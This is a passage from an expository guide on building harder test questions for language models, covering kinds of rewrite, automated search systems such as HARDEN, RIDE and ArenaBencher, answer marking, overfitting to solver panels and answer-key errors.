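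The famous answer may also not always be a mistake. Someone who types a slightly wrong version of a well-known riddle has often misremembered it, and "How is this possible?" is an odd question to ask about a cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is a rational guess when nearly every riddle in the training data has one. They reply that the model has still failed to check whether this question has one. Their reply seems right for a test of careful reading, but less so for a chat with a user who may have mistyped the riddle.

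Some altered puzzles are faulty because they have more than one valid answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per question, but found that some altered riddles also had a valid inventive answer, and changed their main scoring to accept it. In the altered cowboy riddle, for example, a horse called Monday would explain his departure just as well. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, some edits produced several plausible answers, so the researchers added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution". This removes the ambiguity but also gives the model a hint that the obvious answer may be right.

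Evaluators can tell the two kinds of difficulty apart for any changed condition by putting the same logic in a new setting, as Malek and colleagues did. If a model fails the altered question but solves the same logic in an unfamiliar story, the altered question's resemblance to the seed misled it. If it fails both and the question is valid, the new condition probably made the reasoning harder. For the chair question, the new setting could be a bakery with limited demand and a small freezer.

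## Changing what the question asks for

An evaluator can keep every fact in a question and change only what the solver has to find. The new question needs a new answer key, and may be easier than the original.

### Four new targets

| Operation | Applied to the chair question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a formula | "How much does it take in over *n* weeks?" | $2,400*n* |
| Swap a known and an unknown quantity | "In which week do its total takings first pass $100,000?" | Week 42 |
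| Ask for all solutions | "Another workshop works 5 days a week and takes in $7,200 over 3 weeks. List every possible combination of daily output and whole-dollar price." | 24 combinations, from 1 chair at $480 to 480 chairs at $1 |
| Replace yes/no with a value | "By how much do its takings exceed $7,000?" instead of "Do its takings exceed $7,000?" | $200 |

Neither of the first two is much harder than the seed. The formula takes slightly less work, because the solver can stop after multiplying 12, 5 and 40. The second needs one division, $100,000 by $2,400, which gives 41.67. Takings are therefore $98,400 after 41 weeks and $100,800 after 42, and the only trap is rounding down to 41. A frontier model that solves the seed will almost certainly solve both.

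Reversing a question adds more difficulty when it turns a calculation into a search. Multiplying 47 by 59 takes one step, but finding the two primes whose product is 2,773 takes a series of trial divisions. The evaluator can choose the primes first and multiply them, which makes a reliable answer key easy to produce. However, a reversed question may have several answers even if the seed had only one. If the third question in the table asked only how many chairs the other workshop makes a day, all 24 combinations would fit.

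Replacing yes/no with a value mainly removes lucky guesses, much as adding options to a multiple-choice question does. The reasoning stays the same.

### When a general question is harder

Suppose the workshop marks 5 points on the rim of a round tabletop and cuts a straight groove between every two of them, with no three grooves crossing at the same place. How many regions do the grooves make? A solver can draw this and count 16. With 1, 2, 3 and 4 points there are 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, so the obvious guess for *n* points is 2ⁿ⁻¹. But 6 points make 31 regions, not 32. Each groove adds one region and each crossing adds another, so the correct formula is

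1 + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24

The general question is harder than the one about 5 points because the solver has to find a pattern and a reason why it continues.

Generalising can also make a question easier, by revealing the method. In an earlier example, the solver had to find the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷, which is hard until they notice that 23 + 17 divides the sum. If the evaluator asked instead for a factor that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ always has when *n* is odd, the solver would have little to try except *a* + *b*. The general question includes only the features that matter, which the solver would otherwise have to pick out from the particular numbers.

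The opposite move is to replace *n* with a number too large for direct counting. With 25 points, the tabletop has 12,951 regions, so the solver needs the general formula but no longer gets a hint that one exists.

### Rewritten olympiad problems

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, changed what some questions ask for when building IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad published in November 2025. One of the tests, IMO-AnswerBench, has 400 problems with short answers. Experts altered past competition problems so that models couldn't rely on memory, using a mix of rewording, new numbers, distractors and changes to what the question asks for. The researchers call this "robustification".

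One seed question, from the 2005 selection test for the American team, has 2*n* sets, each containing *m* of the numbers from 1 to *mn*. Every number belongs to exactly two sets, and no two sets share more than one number. The solver has to find the largest possible *m* in terms of *n*. Each number belongs to a different pair of sets, so there can't be more numbers than pairs. The sets form *n*(2*n* − 1) pairs, so *m* can be at most 2*n* − 1, and it can reach that value.

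The rewrite fixes *n* at 25, which makes the answer 49. It also mentions a set of 50 random integers and the function *x*² + 2*x* + 1, neither of which matters. In the original, a solver could work out the answers for *n* = 2 and *n* = 3, which are 3 and 5, and guess the formula. The same approach works on the rewrite, but the solver first has to think of trying smaller cases. That is probably a minor obstacle for a strong model, and the counting argument still works with 50 sets.

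Another rewrite disguises the equation. An Austrian problem from 2017 asks for the largest value of *x* + *y* + *z* when *x*, *y* and *z* are positive and 16*xyz* = (*x* + *y*)²(*x* + *z*)². The answer is 4. The rewrite asks for the largest perimeter of a triangle whose sides satisfy

*a*²*b*² = 2(*a* + *b* − *c*)(*b* + *c* − *a*)(*c* + *a* − *b*)

Setting *a* = *x* + *y*, *b* = *x* + *z* and *c* = *y* + *z* turns this back into the original equation. The perimeter is twice *x* + *y* + *z*, so the new answer is 8. A solver who finds the substitution can then use the old method.

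The researchers ran five models eight times on both versions of the test:

| Model | Original problems | Rewrites | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 71.4% | 67.9% | 3.5 |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 1.8 |

These drops are small, equivalent to a rise in difficulty of about 0.17 on the item response scale for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The MATH-Perturb edits that made the old method fail raised difficulty by 1.1 to 1.5 for that study's stronger models, although the problems and models were different. If the two versions were unrelated tests of 400 questions each, the standard error of each drop would be up to about 3 points. Pairing each question with its rewrite would reduce the error, but the published averages don't show by how much.

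The paper's text gives a much larger gap, of up to 11.2 points for o4-mini, but in its table of results, o4-mini's largest drop in any subject is 6.3 points, in combinatorics. The version in the conference proceedings still contains both figures, so the table seems safer to rely on.

Scores fell by an average of 4.8 points in algebra, 3.7 in combinatorics and 2.7 in geometry, but rose by 0.3 in number theory. A single rewrite often combines several edits, and the study doesn't separate their effects, so it's unclear from the results whether the new targets made any difference.

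Newer models do much better on the rewritten problems. By June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max ranked first with 90.0% on LLM Stats' *IMO-AnswerBench* page, which tracks published scores.

### Telling a generator to generalise

Manem, Brahma and colleagues (2025), in *SAND-Math*, had DeepSeek-R1 make questions more general as part of a system for producing training data. They gave the model a question with its solution and difficulty rating, along with a theorem and a mathematical concept picked at random. They prompted it to build a harder problem from all of these and, where appropriate, to replace numbers with parameters or frame the question more generally. In practice, the model often made only one kind of change.

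The average difficulty rating rose from 5.02 to 5.98 out of 10, and the share of questions rated 6 or higher rose from 47.2% to 76.8%. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, assigned these ratings by comparing each question with reference problems, so they don't show that solvers failed the new questions more often. The figures also cover every kind of change, not just generalising.

The paper's example of greater abstraction doesn't really generalise the seed question. The seed describes a bag of red and blue balls. If someone draws two balls, putting the first one back, the chance that both are red is 1/4 and the chance that at least one is red is 3/4. The seed asks how many balls the bag holds, but there is no single answer, because both facts mean only that half the balls are red. The rewrite asks for the smallest *n* such that, however someone colours the numbers from 1 to *n* red or blue, four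 evenly spaced numbers will have the same colour. It has little in common with the seed except the two colours. The rating rose from 2 to 7, but the answer, 35, is a known result that a model could recall instead of working out.

Another example replaces a general case with a specific one. The seed asks how many subsets of the numbers from 1 to *p* − 1 have both a sum and a product divisible by *p*, where *p* is any odd prime. There are none, because a prime can't divide a product of smaller positive numbers. The rewrite asks how many subsets of 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 have a sum divisible by 9 and a product that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9. Its rating rose from 1 to 6. The rewrite takes more work because the condition on the product changed, not because 9 replaced *p*. There are only 64 subsets, and a short program finds the two that qualify, the empty set and {2, 4, 5, 7}.

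To isolate the effect of asking for a general answer, a test must give the same models the same questions with numbers and with variables. Few tests from 2025 or 2026 do this. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) comes close ("CoT" is chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning). It replaced the numbers in school word problems with variables and asked models for an expression. It also tested them on the original questions, the arithmetic alone, and a version where the answer is an expression made of numbers, such as 12 × 5 × 3 × 40 for the chair question.

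*ASyMOB* (2025) compares symbols and numbers in harder algebra. In principle, a model that can solve a problem with symbols can also solve the numeric version by replacing the numbers with symbols, solving, and substituting the numbers back. The researchers replaced the symbols with whole numbers of up to ten digits, and in one version with 1s. Scores fell even with the 1s, which should add no mathematical difficulty. Any gap between a general question and a numeric one may therefore come partly from how the expression looks.

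Generalising should add the most difficulty when the model has to discover a pattern, as in the tabletop question, but neither test requires this. How much difficulty it adds for current frontier models is still unclear.

### Marking a general answer

A solver could write the takings after *n* weeks as 2,400*n*, as 60*n* × 40 or as 12 × 5 × 40 × *n*. A program that compares text would accept only the form in the answer key. Algebra software can often show that two formulas are equivalent. Another check is to substitute several values of *n* into both, but a wrong formula can pass if the values are small. In the tabletop question, the wrong formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ matches the right one for every *n* from 1 to 5.

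Evaluators also use models to mark answers. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* compares GPT-4o-mini's marking with the researchers' own on 120 answers. GPT-4o-mini correctly accepted *xu* + *yu* + *zu* for *u*(*x* + *y* + *z*), but it also accepted 12*y* when the correct answer was 12*y*/*x*. Substituting *x* = 2 into both expressions would have exposed the mistake.

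In another disagreement, the researchers rejected the model's answer, *xz*(1 − *y*/100), because the answer key was *xz*(1 − *y*)/100. If *y* was a percentage discount, the model was right and the key had a misplaced bracket.

Luong and colleagues' automatic marker for short answers was 98.9% accurate, or four or five errors in 400 answers. That error rate matters when the drop being measured is only 2 points.

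To make marking easier, evaluators often turn a general answer back into a single number. Even the prompt in *SAND-Math* that encourages generalising requires "a single final integer answer". Luong and colleagues give several examples:

| Original answer | New target | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers and all powers of 2 | How many there are from 2 to 2,000 | 1,009 |
| 0 if *m* is odd, 1 if *m* is even | The sum of the squares of these values for *m* from 1 to 2,025 | 1,012 |
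| A 1 followed by 2,024 copies of 2,051,324 | The sum of the list | 4,151,879,777 |

A solver is very unlikely to get any of these numbers by blind guessing, but grading a single number checks less of the solver's work than grading the full answer. In the first row, a solver who wrongly left out 2 and included 6 would still get 1,009. In the second, a solver could get the answer by calculating the first few values and noticing that they alternate, without proving that the pattern continues.

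A small number is easier to guess. One seed asks whether a certain fraction can equal the same whole number for infinitely many choices of *a*, *b* and *c*. It can, so a solver has an even chance of guessing correctly. The rewrite uses the fraction

((*a* + *b*)(*b* + *c*)(*c* + *a*) + *a* + *b* + *c*) / 4*abc*

and asks for the smallest whole number that it equals for infinitely many sets of three different positive integers. The answer is 3. But (*a* + *b*)(*b* + *c*)(*c* + *a*) is always at least 8*abc* for positive numbers, so the fraction is always greater than 2. A solver who notices this can guess 3 and skip the proof that infinitely many sets reach it, which is probably the hard part.

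Asking for a decimal answer causes a different problem, because a model may correctly find an exact answer such as π⁴/16 but miscalculate the decimal, which is about 6.09. *INTEGRALBENCH* (2025) marks models on both forms of an integral's value, and every model did better on the exact one. Unless the evaluator wants to test arithmetic, a whole number or an exact form is a better answer to ask for.

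Short answers also don't show whether the solver justified the result. In one of IMO-Bench's proof problems, o3 had to find every function that met certain conditions. It tried only functions of the form *ax* + *b*, found 5*x*, and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, so o3 would have received full credit on a short-answer test, but its proof would earn few or no points in a competition.

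Asking for a proof closes this gap. When human experts graded models on IMO-Bench's advanced proof problems in 2025, o3 scored 20.5% and Grok 4 scored 18.6%, far below their short-answer scores. The two tests use different problems, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much difficulty requiring a proof adds.

Proofs are also harder to mark. The researchers' automatic proof marker had a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its average scores for 14 models correlated closely with the experts' (0.93 on the advanced problems), but it sometimes missed serious errors in logic or marked down an unusual proof that was largely correct.

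## Choosing and combining rewrites by comparison and automated search

To find out which kind of rewrite works best, an evaluator can apply several kinds to the same seed questions and compare the accuracy drops. This comparison produces rules that the evaluator can reuse on other questions. The evaluator can also have a program try many rewrites of each question and keep the ones that models fail, but this produces only a set of questions, which may be hard only for the models that guided the search.

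### Comparing kinds of rewrite on the same seeds

GSM-Plus, an early comparison from 2024, applied a fixed list of operations to GSM8K questions, including changing the numbers and the arithmetic, and many models of the time lost a lot of accuracy. *RIDE* points out that applying operations by rule can make a question unsolvable, and that work of this kind mostly used easy seed questions.

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, replaced the fixed list with rules that a program learns separately for each model. An atomic concept edit adds, removes or replaces one idea in a prompt. Their mathematics seeds are tiny problems such as "a=1, b=2, c=a+b. What is c?", so algebra software can solve an edited version and supply the new answer key, provided it can read the problem. A significant number of edits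 produced problems that it couldn't read, so the researchers added a step in which a language model tries to repair them. The program works in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposes edits to 100 seeds, with up to three edits in a row.
2. The model under test answers each edited question, and the algebra software marks the answer.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarises the results, about 400 usable edits, as a short list of good and bad strategies.
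4. A language model uses the list to predict which edits made the tested model fail. Its wrong predictions guide the next version of the list, over ten rounds.

The four models ended up with different lists:

| Model | Effective edits | Ineffective edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Adding an exponent or root; adding a distractor variable; reusing a variable from another equation | Changing a value; swapping an operator, such as + for − |
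| o4-mini | Turning one equation into a system; raising the order of an equation | Swapping an operator; adding an unused variable; adding an easy last step |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adding exponents, roots or trigonometry; making one variable depend on another; putting several operations in one step | Changing a value; adding a variable or equation that doesn't affect the answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moving parentheses; swapping an operator; adding an exponent | Changing a value; adding a variable or constant; replacing a variable with an expression |

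Changing a value is on the ineffective list for three of the four models, which agrees with the evidence that new numbers alone rarely make a question harder for a strong model. Adding a constant is on that list only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Exponents are on the effective list for GPT-5 and both Gemini models, and the quadratic and cubic equations listed for o4-mini also involve powers.

Kalibhat and colleagues conclude that distractor variables confuse GPT-5 but leave o4-mini and the Gemini 2.5 models largely unaffected. The lists for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash support this directly. The evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker, because its rule is about adding a variable or constant to an existing equation, which, unlike adding a distractor, changes the answer.

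The researchers then tested the rules on 30 new questions. The last two columns give the share of questions that the model failed within four edits.

| Model | Correct predictions from the rules | Failed, edits without rules | Failed, edits with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 13.4% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.9% | 22.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 17.5% | 46.6% |
| o4-mini | 69.5% | 10.1% | 87.4% |

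The rules clearly help find questions that the models fail, but they are weaker as explanations. The rules for Gemini 2.5 Pro predict 67% of outcomes correctly, compared with about half for guessing, so they miss much of what makes an edit work.

Four edited versions of a question also give a model four chances to answer wrongly. If o4-mini were equally likely to get each version wrong, that chance would be about 2.6% without the rules and 40% with them. The results are averages over ten runs, but every run used the same 30 questions, so the rates could be quite different on another set of questions.

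Some of the added difficulty may also be trivial. An exponent can turn a short sum into a number with dozens of digits, which a model with a calculator would handle easily. Raising the order of an equation can give it two solutions. For example, −3 is a correct answer to *x*² = 9 unless the question rules out negative numbers. These rules work well for confusing models with equations, but they would need to be tested again before being applied to word problems or competition mathematics.

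### Combining kinds of rewrite

Different kinds of rewrite are easy to combine. In the week-by-week version of the chair workshop question, limited demand reduces the workshop's revenue from $7,200 to $7,000. A second rewrite could have the workshop pay 10% of that in tax and split the rest between four owners, so that each gets $1,575. With the first change, direct multiplication no longer gives the right revenue, and the second adds more steps after the revenue is found.

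Generators also combine different kinds of rewrite without being told to. Over 60% of the rewritten competition problems in *RIDE* use at least two of the six kinds, according to labels from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The most common pattern, in 44.3% of them, mixes a surface change (wording, distractors or numbers) with a deeper one (extra steps, conditions or target).

To test whether two changes together add more difficulty than the sum of their separate effects, an evaluator needs four versions of each question: the seed, one version with each change alone, and one with both. Suppose a model solves 95% of the seeds, 90% of the versions with an extra step and 88% of those with a changed condition. On the item response scale, the extra step adds about 0.75 to the difficulty and the changed condition about 0.95. If these effects add up, the model should solve about 78% of the combined versions.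 A much lower score would mean that each change adds more difficulty when the other is present. *RIDE* reports accuracy for each kind of rewrite, but most of its questions contain several kinds, so its results can't separate their effects.

### Why asking once often fails

Kumaran and colleagues compared HARDEN, their search system, with the obvious method of asking a strong model for a harder question. They used 200 questions from each of three tests. FinQA questions require calculations from company reports, PubMedQA has yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts, and ContractNLI questions are about whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement.

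In the first baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 received each question with its answer and five examples of hard questions, and wrote one harder version with the same answer. In the second, it could also search the web for realistic details. If a version failed the checks, the researchers kept the original question. The table gives average accuracy for three Qwen3.5 models with 35 to 397 billion parameters.

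| Test | Original | One request | One request with web search | HARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 72.6% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| PubMedQA | 76.9% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| ContractNLI | 71.6% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 56.0% |

A single rewriting request hardly changed the scores on FinQA and ContractNLI, and made PubMedQA easier. Opus mostly lengthened or paraphrased the text. In one abstract, it expanded "15 degrees head-down tilt" into a longer description of the same position. The evidence for the answer was still easy to see, and the fuller description may have made it easier to follow. Web search made the rewrites look more authentic but rarely made them harder.

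Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found a similar problem with two human-written reading tests. CondaQA asks about the implications of negated statements, and DROP requires counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a passage. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the same kinds of passages and refined their prompts until most of its questions and edits met the original guidelines. For the final comparison, they kept only items that one researcher judged valid and whose answer at least two of three people agreed on.

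All seven models scored higher on the model-written version of DROP, by 17 to 22 points. On CondaQA's basic questions, six scored higher, by 6 to 15 points, and Llama-3.3-70B scored the same. But when a model had to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage, Llama's score fell from 53.0% on the human-written questions to 40.9% on the model-written ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 54.0% to 39.5%. o3-mini also moved from sixth place on the human-written CondaQA questions to first on the model-written ones.

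Reading the questions would not have revealed this. In five of six comparisons, 16 language researchers preferred GPT-4 Turbo's work to the human work more often than the reverse, though sometimes by tiny margins. Gill and colleagues suspect that the model followed the guidelines more closely and produced simpler items.

The comparison isn't quite even, because DROP's question writers had to produce questions that an earlier reading system couldn't answer, and GPT-4 Turbo didn't. The researchers refined their prompts for validity and never selected for difficulty. The result therefore shows only that a valid question written to a specification isn't automatically hard, not that models can't write hard questions. HARDEN's baselines are stronger evidence on whether models can write hard questions, since they used a much newer generator and explicitly asked it for difficulty.

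### How HARDEN searches

HARDEN, published in September 2026, adds the feedback that a single request lacks. It works like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 studies the 200 questions with their answers and lists eight to eleven ways to complicate them. Its ten for FinQA include replacing table labels with accountants' shorthand, adding similar rows to a table, and moving a fact into a footnote.
2. A second agent collects real documents from the field and writes a rubric for judging whether a rewrite looks realistic.
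3. Taking one seed at a time, Opus writes 11 versions, each with one kind of complication.
4. Opus checks each version three times to see whether the original answer still follows. It then checks the survivors three times for realism. A version needs two votes out of three on both, and a program confirms that the format is intact.
5. The model under test answers each remaining version ten times. HARDEN rejects any version that the model never solves and keeps the five with the lowest scores.
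6. The lowest-scoring version becomes the starting point for the next round. After four rounds, HARDEN returns the hardest version it has found, or the seed if nothing scored lower.

To decide which complications to try next, HARDEN gives each one a priority of

4*I*/*A* + *G*/*A*

where *A* is how often it has tried the complication, *G* is how often the result passed the checks, and *I* is how often it lowered the model's score. A complication that passed three times out of four and lowered the score twice gets 2.75, and an untried one gets 1.5. HARDEN also adds points for complications that looked promising at the start, and deducts them for ones that keep failing or that the current version already contains. For FinQA, the researchers added fixed bonuses of 5 and 4 points to two complications involving tables. The formula itself can't give more than 5, so they had largely decided in advance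 what the search would try first.

The rewrites can be surprisingly bland. In one ContractNLI example, the correct answer is that a non-disclosure agreement does not mention a certain duty to destroy or return information. HARDEN added ceremonial "whereas" clauses at the beginning and addresses at the end, and left the operative clauses unchanged. The largest Qwen model answered correctly ten times out of ten before the rewrite and three times out of ten after it. These additions are ordinary distractors, but it took a search to find that they worked on this contract.

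### How much harder HARDEN's questions are

HARDEN lowered accuracy by an average of 22.7 points from the original questions, according to the paper's results table, although the abstract describes this as the drop relative to the single-request baselines. The search found a harder version for about half of the seeds, compared with about 13% for a single request.

Kumaran and colleagues don't mention collecting new answers to the chosen versions. The published scores seem to come from the same ten answers that HARDEN used to choose those versions, which is the selection trap again. Suppose a model solves every version of a question 90% of the time, and all 44 versions pass the checks. The lowest of the 44 scores would average about 65%, an apparent drop of 25 points even though no version is harder.

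That is an upper limit on the effect of luck for such a question, since many versions fail the checks and luck has no effect on a question that the model always solves. Luck can't explain the largest drops, such as the one on PubMedQA, where the 397-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 30.7% on the 122 questions that HARDEN made harder for it. Luck could explain much of the smallest drop, on FinQA, where the middle-sized model's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 68.1% on 101 questions.

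On PubMedQA, the middle-sized model scored 33.5% over all 200 questions, about what guessing among three answers would give. A score this low could mean that the evidence is hard to find, or that the rewrite made the question so vague that the original answer no longer follows. HARDEN's rule against versions that the model never solves does little to exclude the second case, because a model can match a wrong answer key by chance at least once in ten attempts. A small human study of the checks, covered in the next section, doesn't settle which explanation is right.

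All three tested models belong to one family, and the researchers switched their reasoning off. In earlier experiments, reasoning provided most of the protection against distractors, so a model that uses it might well ignore the extra clauses and table rows. The researchers turned reasoning on for 15 original questions per test and saw no consistent benefit, but that doesn't show how it would affect the rewrites.

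HARDEN also ran a separate search for each of the three models, so the models answered different rewritten questions and their final scores can't be used to rank them. To compare the models, an evaluator would have to merge the three sets of questions and give the full set to every model.

### Other signals that can guide a search

HARDEN looks for questions that one model fails. Other systems use a different signal, which changes both the cost and the questions they produce.

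#### A prediction of difficulty

*RIDE* does most of its work in advance. It had 35 models answer 2,000 mathematics questions and used item response theory to estimate how hard each question was. It then trained a small neural network, the ranker, to predict which of two questions is harder from numerical summaries of their text. The ranker removes the need to run 35 models on each new rewrite.

The researchers used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the generator. The difficulty reward is the ranker's probability that the rewrite is harder than the seed, minus its probability that the seed is harder. The correctness reward is 1 if GPT-5-mini accepts the rewrite and −1 if it doesn't. The total reward is the average of the two. For example, if the ranker's probabilities are 80% and 20%, a correct rewrite gets 0.8 and a faulty one gets −0.2. A faulty rewrite can get at most 0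 and a correct one at least 0, so giving up correctness for difficulty never increases the total.

The ranker is the weak part, scoring 72% on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking 100%. Training also changed the generator less than the design suggests. The ranker's estimate of the probability that a rewrite was harder than its seed rose from 74.6% before training to 80.2% after. GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of the trained generator's rewrites correct, up from 40.0%, so GPT-5 and human checkers had to filter the rewrites before using them in a test.

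One of *RIDE*'s training examples shows how a rewrite can look harder without being a better question. The seed question is how many times someone must draw 10 marbles from a bag of 100 to have a 95% chance of seeing every marble. The rewrite raises the chance to 99% and requires two named approximations, which give 93 draws, but the exact answer is 88. A solver who used the exact probability instead would be marked wrong. Naming the approximations also gives away most of the method.

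*RIDE* reports an average score drop of 21.73%, but this is relative to each model's original score, not in percentage points, and the two tests have only 30 and 40 questions. The largest drop, 88.9%, was for Llama 4 Scout, which went from nine correct answers to one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score didn't drop on either test.

#### The failures of several models

*ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) selects rewrites that are hard for several models at once. GPT-4o describes the skill that a question tests, writes five new versions and checks their answers. Three models, drawn from a pool of six small open ones, try each version. The three versions with the worst average results become examples for the next round, for three rounds in total. The researchers compared this method with using one model's results at a time. Spread is the average distance, in points, between a model's score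 and the mean.

| | Original | One model guides | Three models guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, average accuracy | 71.2% | 46.8% | 37.9% |
| GSM8K, spread | 15.2 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, average accuracy | 56.3% | 39.7% | 32.7% |
| CommonsenseQA, spread | 8.5 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

Guiding the search with three models instead of one made the questions harder for the pool of six models, but some of that gain comes from testing on the guides themselves. With three guides, each question had been chosen to be hard for half of the models it was tested on, rather than for just one of them. The researchers tested no model from outside the pool.

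The paper's abstract also reports better separation between models, but the spread fell on both tests when three models guided the search. Liu and colleagues aimed to improve fairness too, which they define as failures falling evenly across the models. By their formulas, fairness is exactly 100 minus the spread, so no rewrite can improve both. Searching for questions that every model fails tends to make the models' results more similar, so an evaluator who wants to separate the models has to reward separation directly.

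#### Novelty, or the generation procedure

InfoSynth (2026) mutates and combines programming problems. It measures how new and varied the results are without running models on them, and uses neither failures nor predicted difficulty. This takes little compute, but a new and unusual problem may still be easy.

*MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for improvements to the program that creates, tests and marks the tasks, rather than only to the tasks themselves. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 proposes changes to the program, and each new version produces a whole new benchmark, which Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 attempt. The system rewards a low average score and a wide gap between the two models' scores, and the agent can read all the earlier programs and results before its next proposal. For mathematics, 60% of the accepted changes concerned how to write the tasks,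 while for programming the largest share, 39%, concerned how to measure the results.

The researchers started from AIME 2024 and ran five rounds. They tested five models that had taken no part in the search, with these results:

| Model | Original | Plain prompting | Fixed program with feedback | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 90.0% | 100% | 76.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.0% | 100% | 81.7% | 32.2% |
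| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 100% | 63.3% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.0% | 87.5% | 60.0% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 4.4% |

Plain prompting made the test easier for every model, as a single request had with PubMedQA. Adding feedback made the test harder instead, and changing the program as well lowered scores much further.

These drops are too large to be chance, but they don't all reflect harder mathematics. Claude Opus 5 judged that only 70% of the final tasks were well formed, tested the intended ability and had a reliable marker. The researchers also capped each response at 32,000 tokens. Kimi-K2.5's average response grew from about 14,200 tokens to 29,000, so many of its responses must have come close to the cap, and some probably hit it before reaching an answer.

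The rewrites can also drift far from their seeds. In one programming seed, the task is to give a list of numbers that meets a condition. Nine rounds later, the task is to find a hidden flaw in a program that checks such lists. The new task may be a good test of reading code, but scores on it aren't comparable with scores on the seed.

### Overfitting to the solver panel

*MetaBench-Harness*, BenchEvolver and AgentGAN tested models that had not guided their searches. HARDEN and ArenaBencher did not, so nobody knows how much of their difficulty carries over to other models. *RIDE* is in between, because its 23 test models include several of the 35 used to train the ranker as well as new models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4.

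Overfitting usually makes questions hardest for the models in the panel, but it can also favour one of them. In the *MetaBench-Harness* mathematics experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 73.3% to 63.3%, while the outside models lost between 36 and 69 points. Claude had written the tasks, so it may have favoured ones that it could solve. The reward was also higher for tasks that one of the two guiding models solved and the other failed, and GPT-5.4, running without reasoning, had solved only 6.7% of the original problems. A task that Claude failed too would have lowered the average score but closed the gap between the two models. Ranking Claude against the other models on this test would be unfair to them.

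An evaluator therefore needs outside models from other families, as with any selected questions. If possible, the evaluator should also exclude both the generator and the solver panel from the final ranking.

### Cost

Costs vary enormously between designs. These are the most that each system does for one seed:

| Method | Before the first rewrite | For each seed |
|---|---|---|
| One request, with HARDEN's checks | 1,000 answers to find hard examples, and a study of real documents | 1 writing request and 6 checks |
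| ArenaBencher | Nothing | 15 versions, each with a check and results from 3 models |
| HARDEN | A study of the questions and of real documents | 4 writing requests, 264 checks and 440 answers |
| *RIDE* | 70,000 answers, then training two models | A few rewrites by a small model, plus a filter |

HARDEN's full experiment ran 1,800 searches, which could have required up to 792,000 answers. About half of the searches returned the seed unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues publish no total cost but warn that the method is substantially more expensive than a single request and advise users to consider whether it is worth the money.

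Some of the expense looks avoidable. HARDEN has Opus check every version before a much smaller model tries to answer it. If the checks cost more than the answers, it would be cheaper to collect two or three answers first and drop the versions that the smaller model solves every time. An evaluator can also stop after the first round for seeds where no rewrite has worked. *RIDE*'s approach makes sense for someone who needs thousands of rewrites, but it makes little sense for a test of 30 questions.

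### Loss of variety

A search that learns which changes make questions harder will repeat them. HARDEN prioritizes complications that have lowered scores, and ArenaBencher shows its generator the hardest versions so far. If a model does poorly with exponents, a search without limits could return a test full of them, and the low average score would mostly measure that one weakness.

Kalibhat and colleagues measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which rises as questions share more runs of words. Rewrites scored 0.01 to 0.07 without the rules and 0.10 to 0.24 with them, so the rules made the questions more alike, though still less alike than the seeds, which scored 0.35. Self-BLEU measures only wording, so thirty questions that all add an exponent could still score low if their texts differed.

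HARDEN reduces repetition by favoring complications that the current version doesn't contain. This varies the changes within one question, but the same few complications can still dominate the whole test. An evaluator can set a test-wide limit, such as no more than a quarter of the questions from any one kind of rewrite, and report accuracy for each kind separately. The limit will probably raise the average score a little. It also makes it easier to see whether a model is weak in general or struggles with only one kind of change.

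## Checking that a harder question is still solvable and correctly marked

Suppose models score 95% on the seed questions and would score 90% on sound rewrites. If 10% of the rewrites have a wrong answer key, and the models never match a wrong key, the measured score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Of the 14-point drop, 5 points come from harder questions and 9 are false difficulty caused by the wrong keys.

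Wrong keys also narrow the score gap between models, because a model that answers more questions correctly loses more points. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves 90% of sound rewrites drops to 81% and one that solves 40% drops to 36%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 45.

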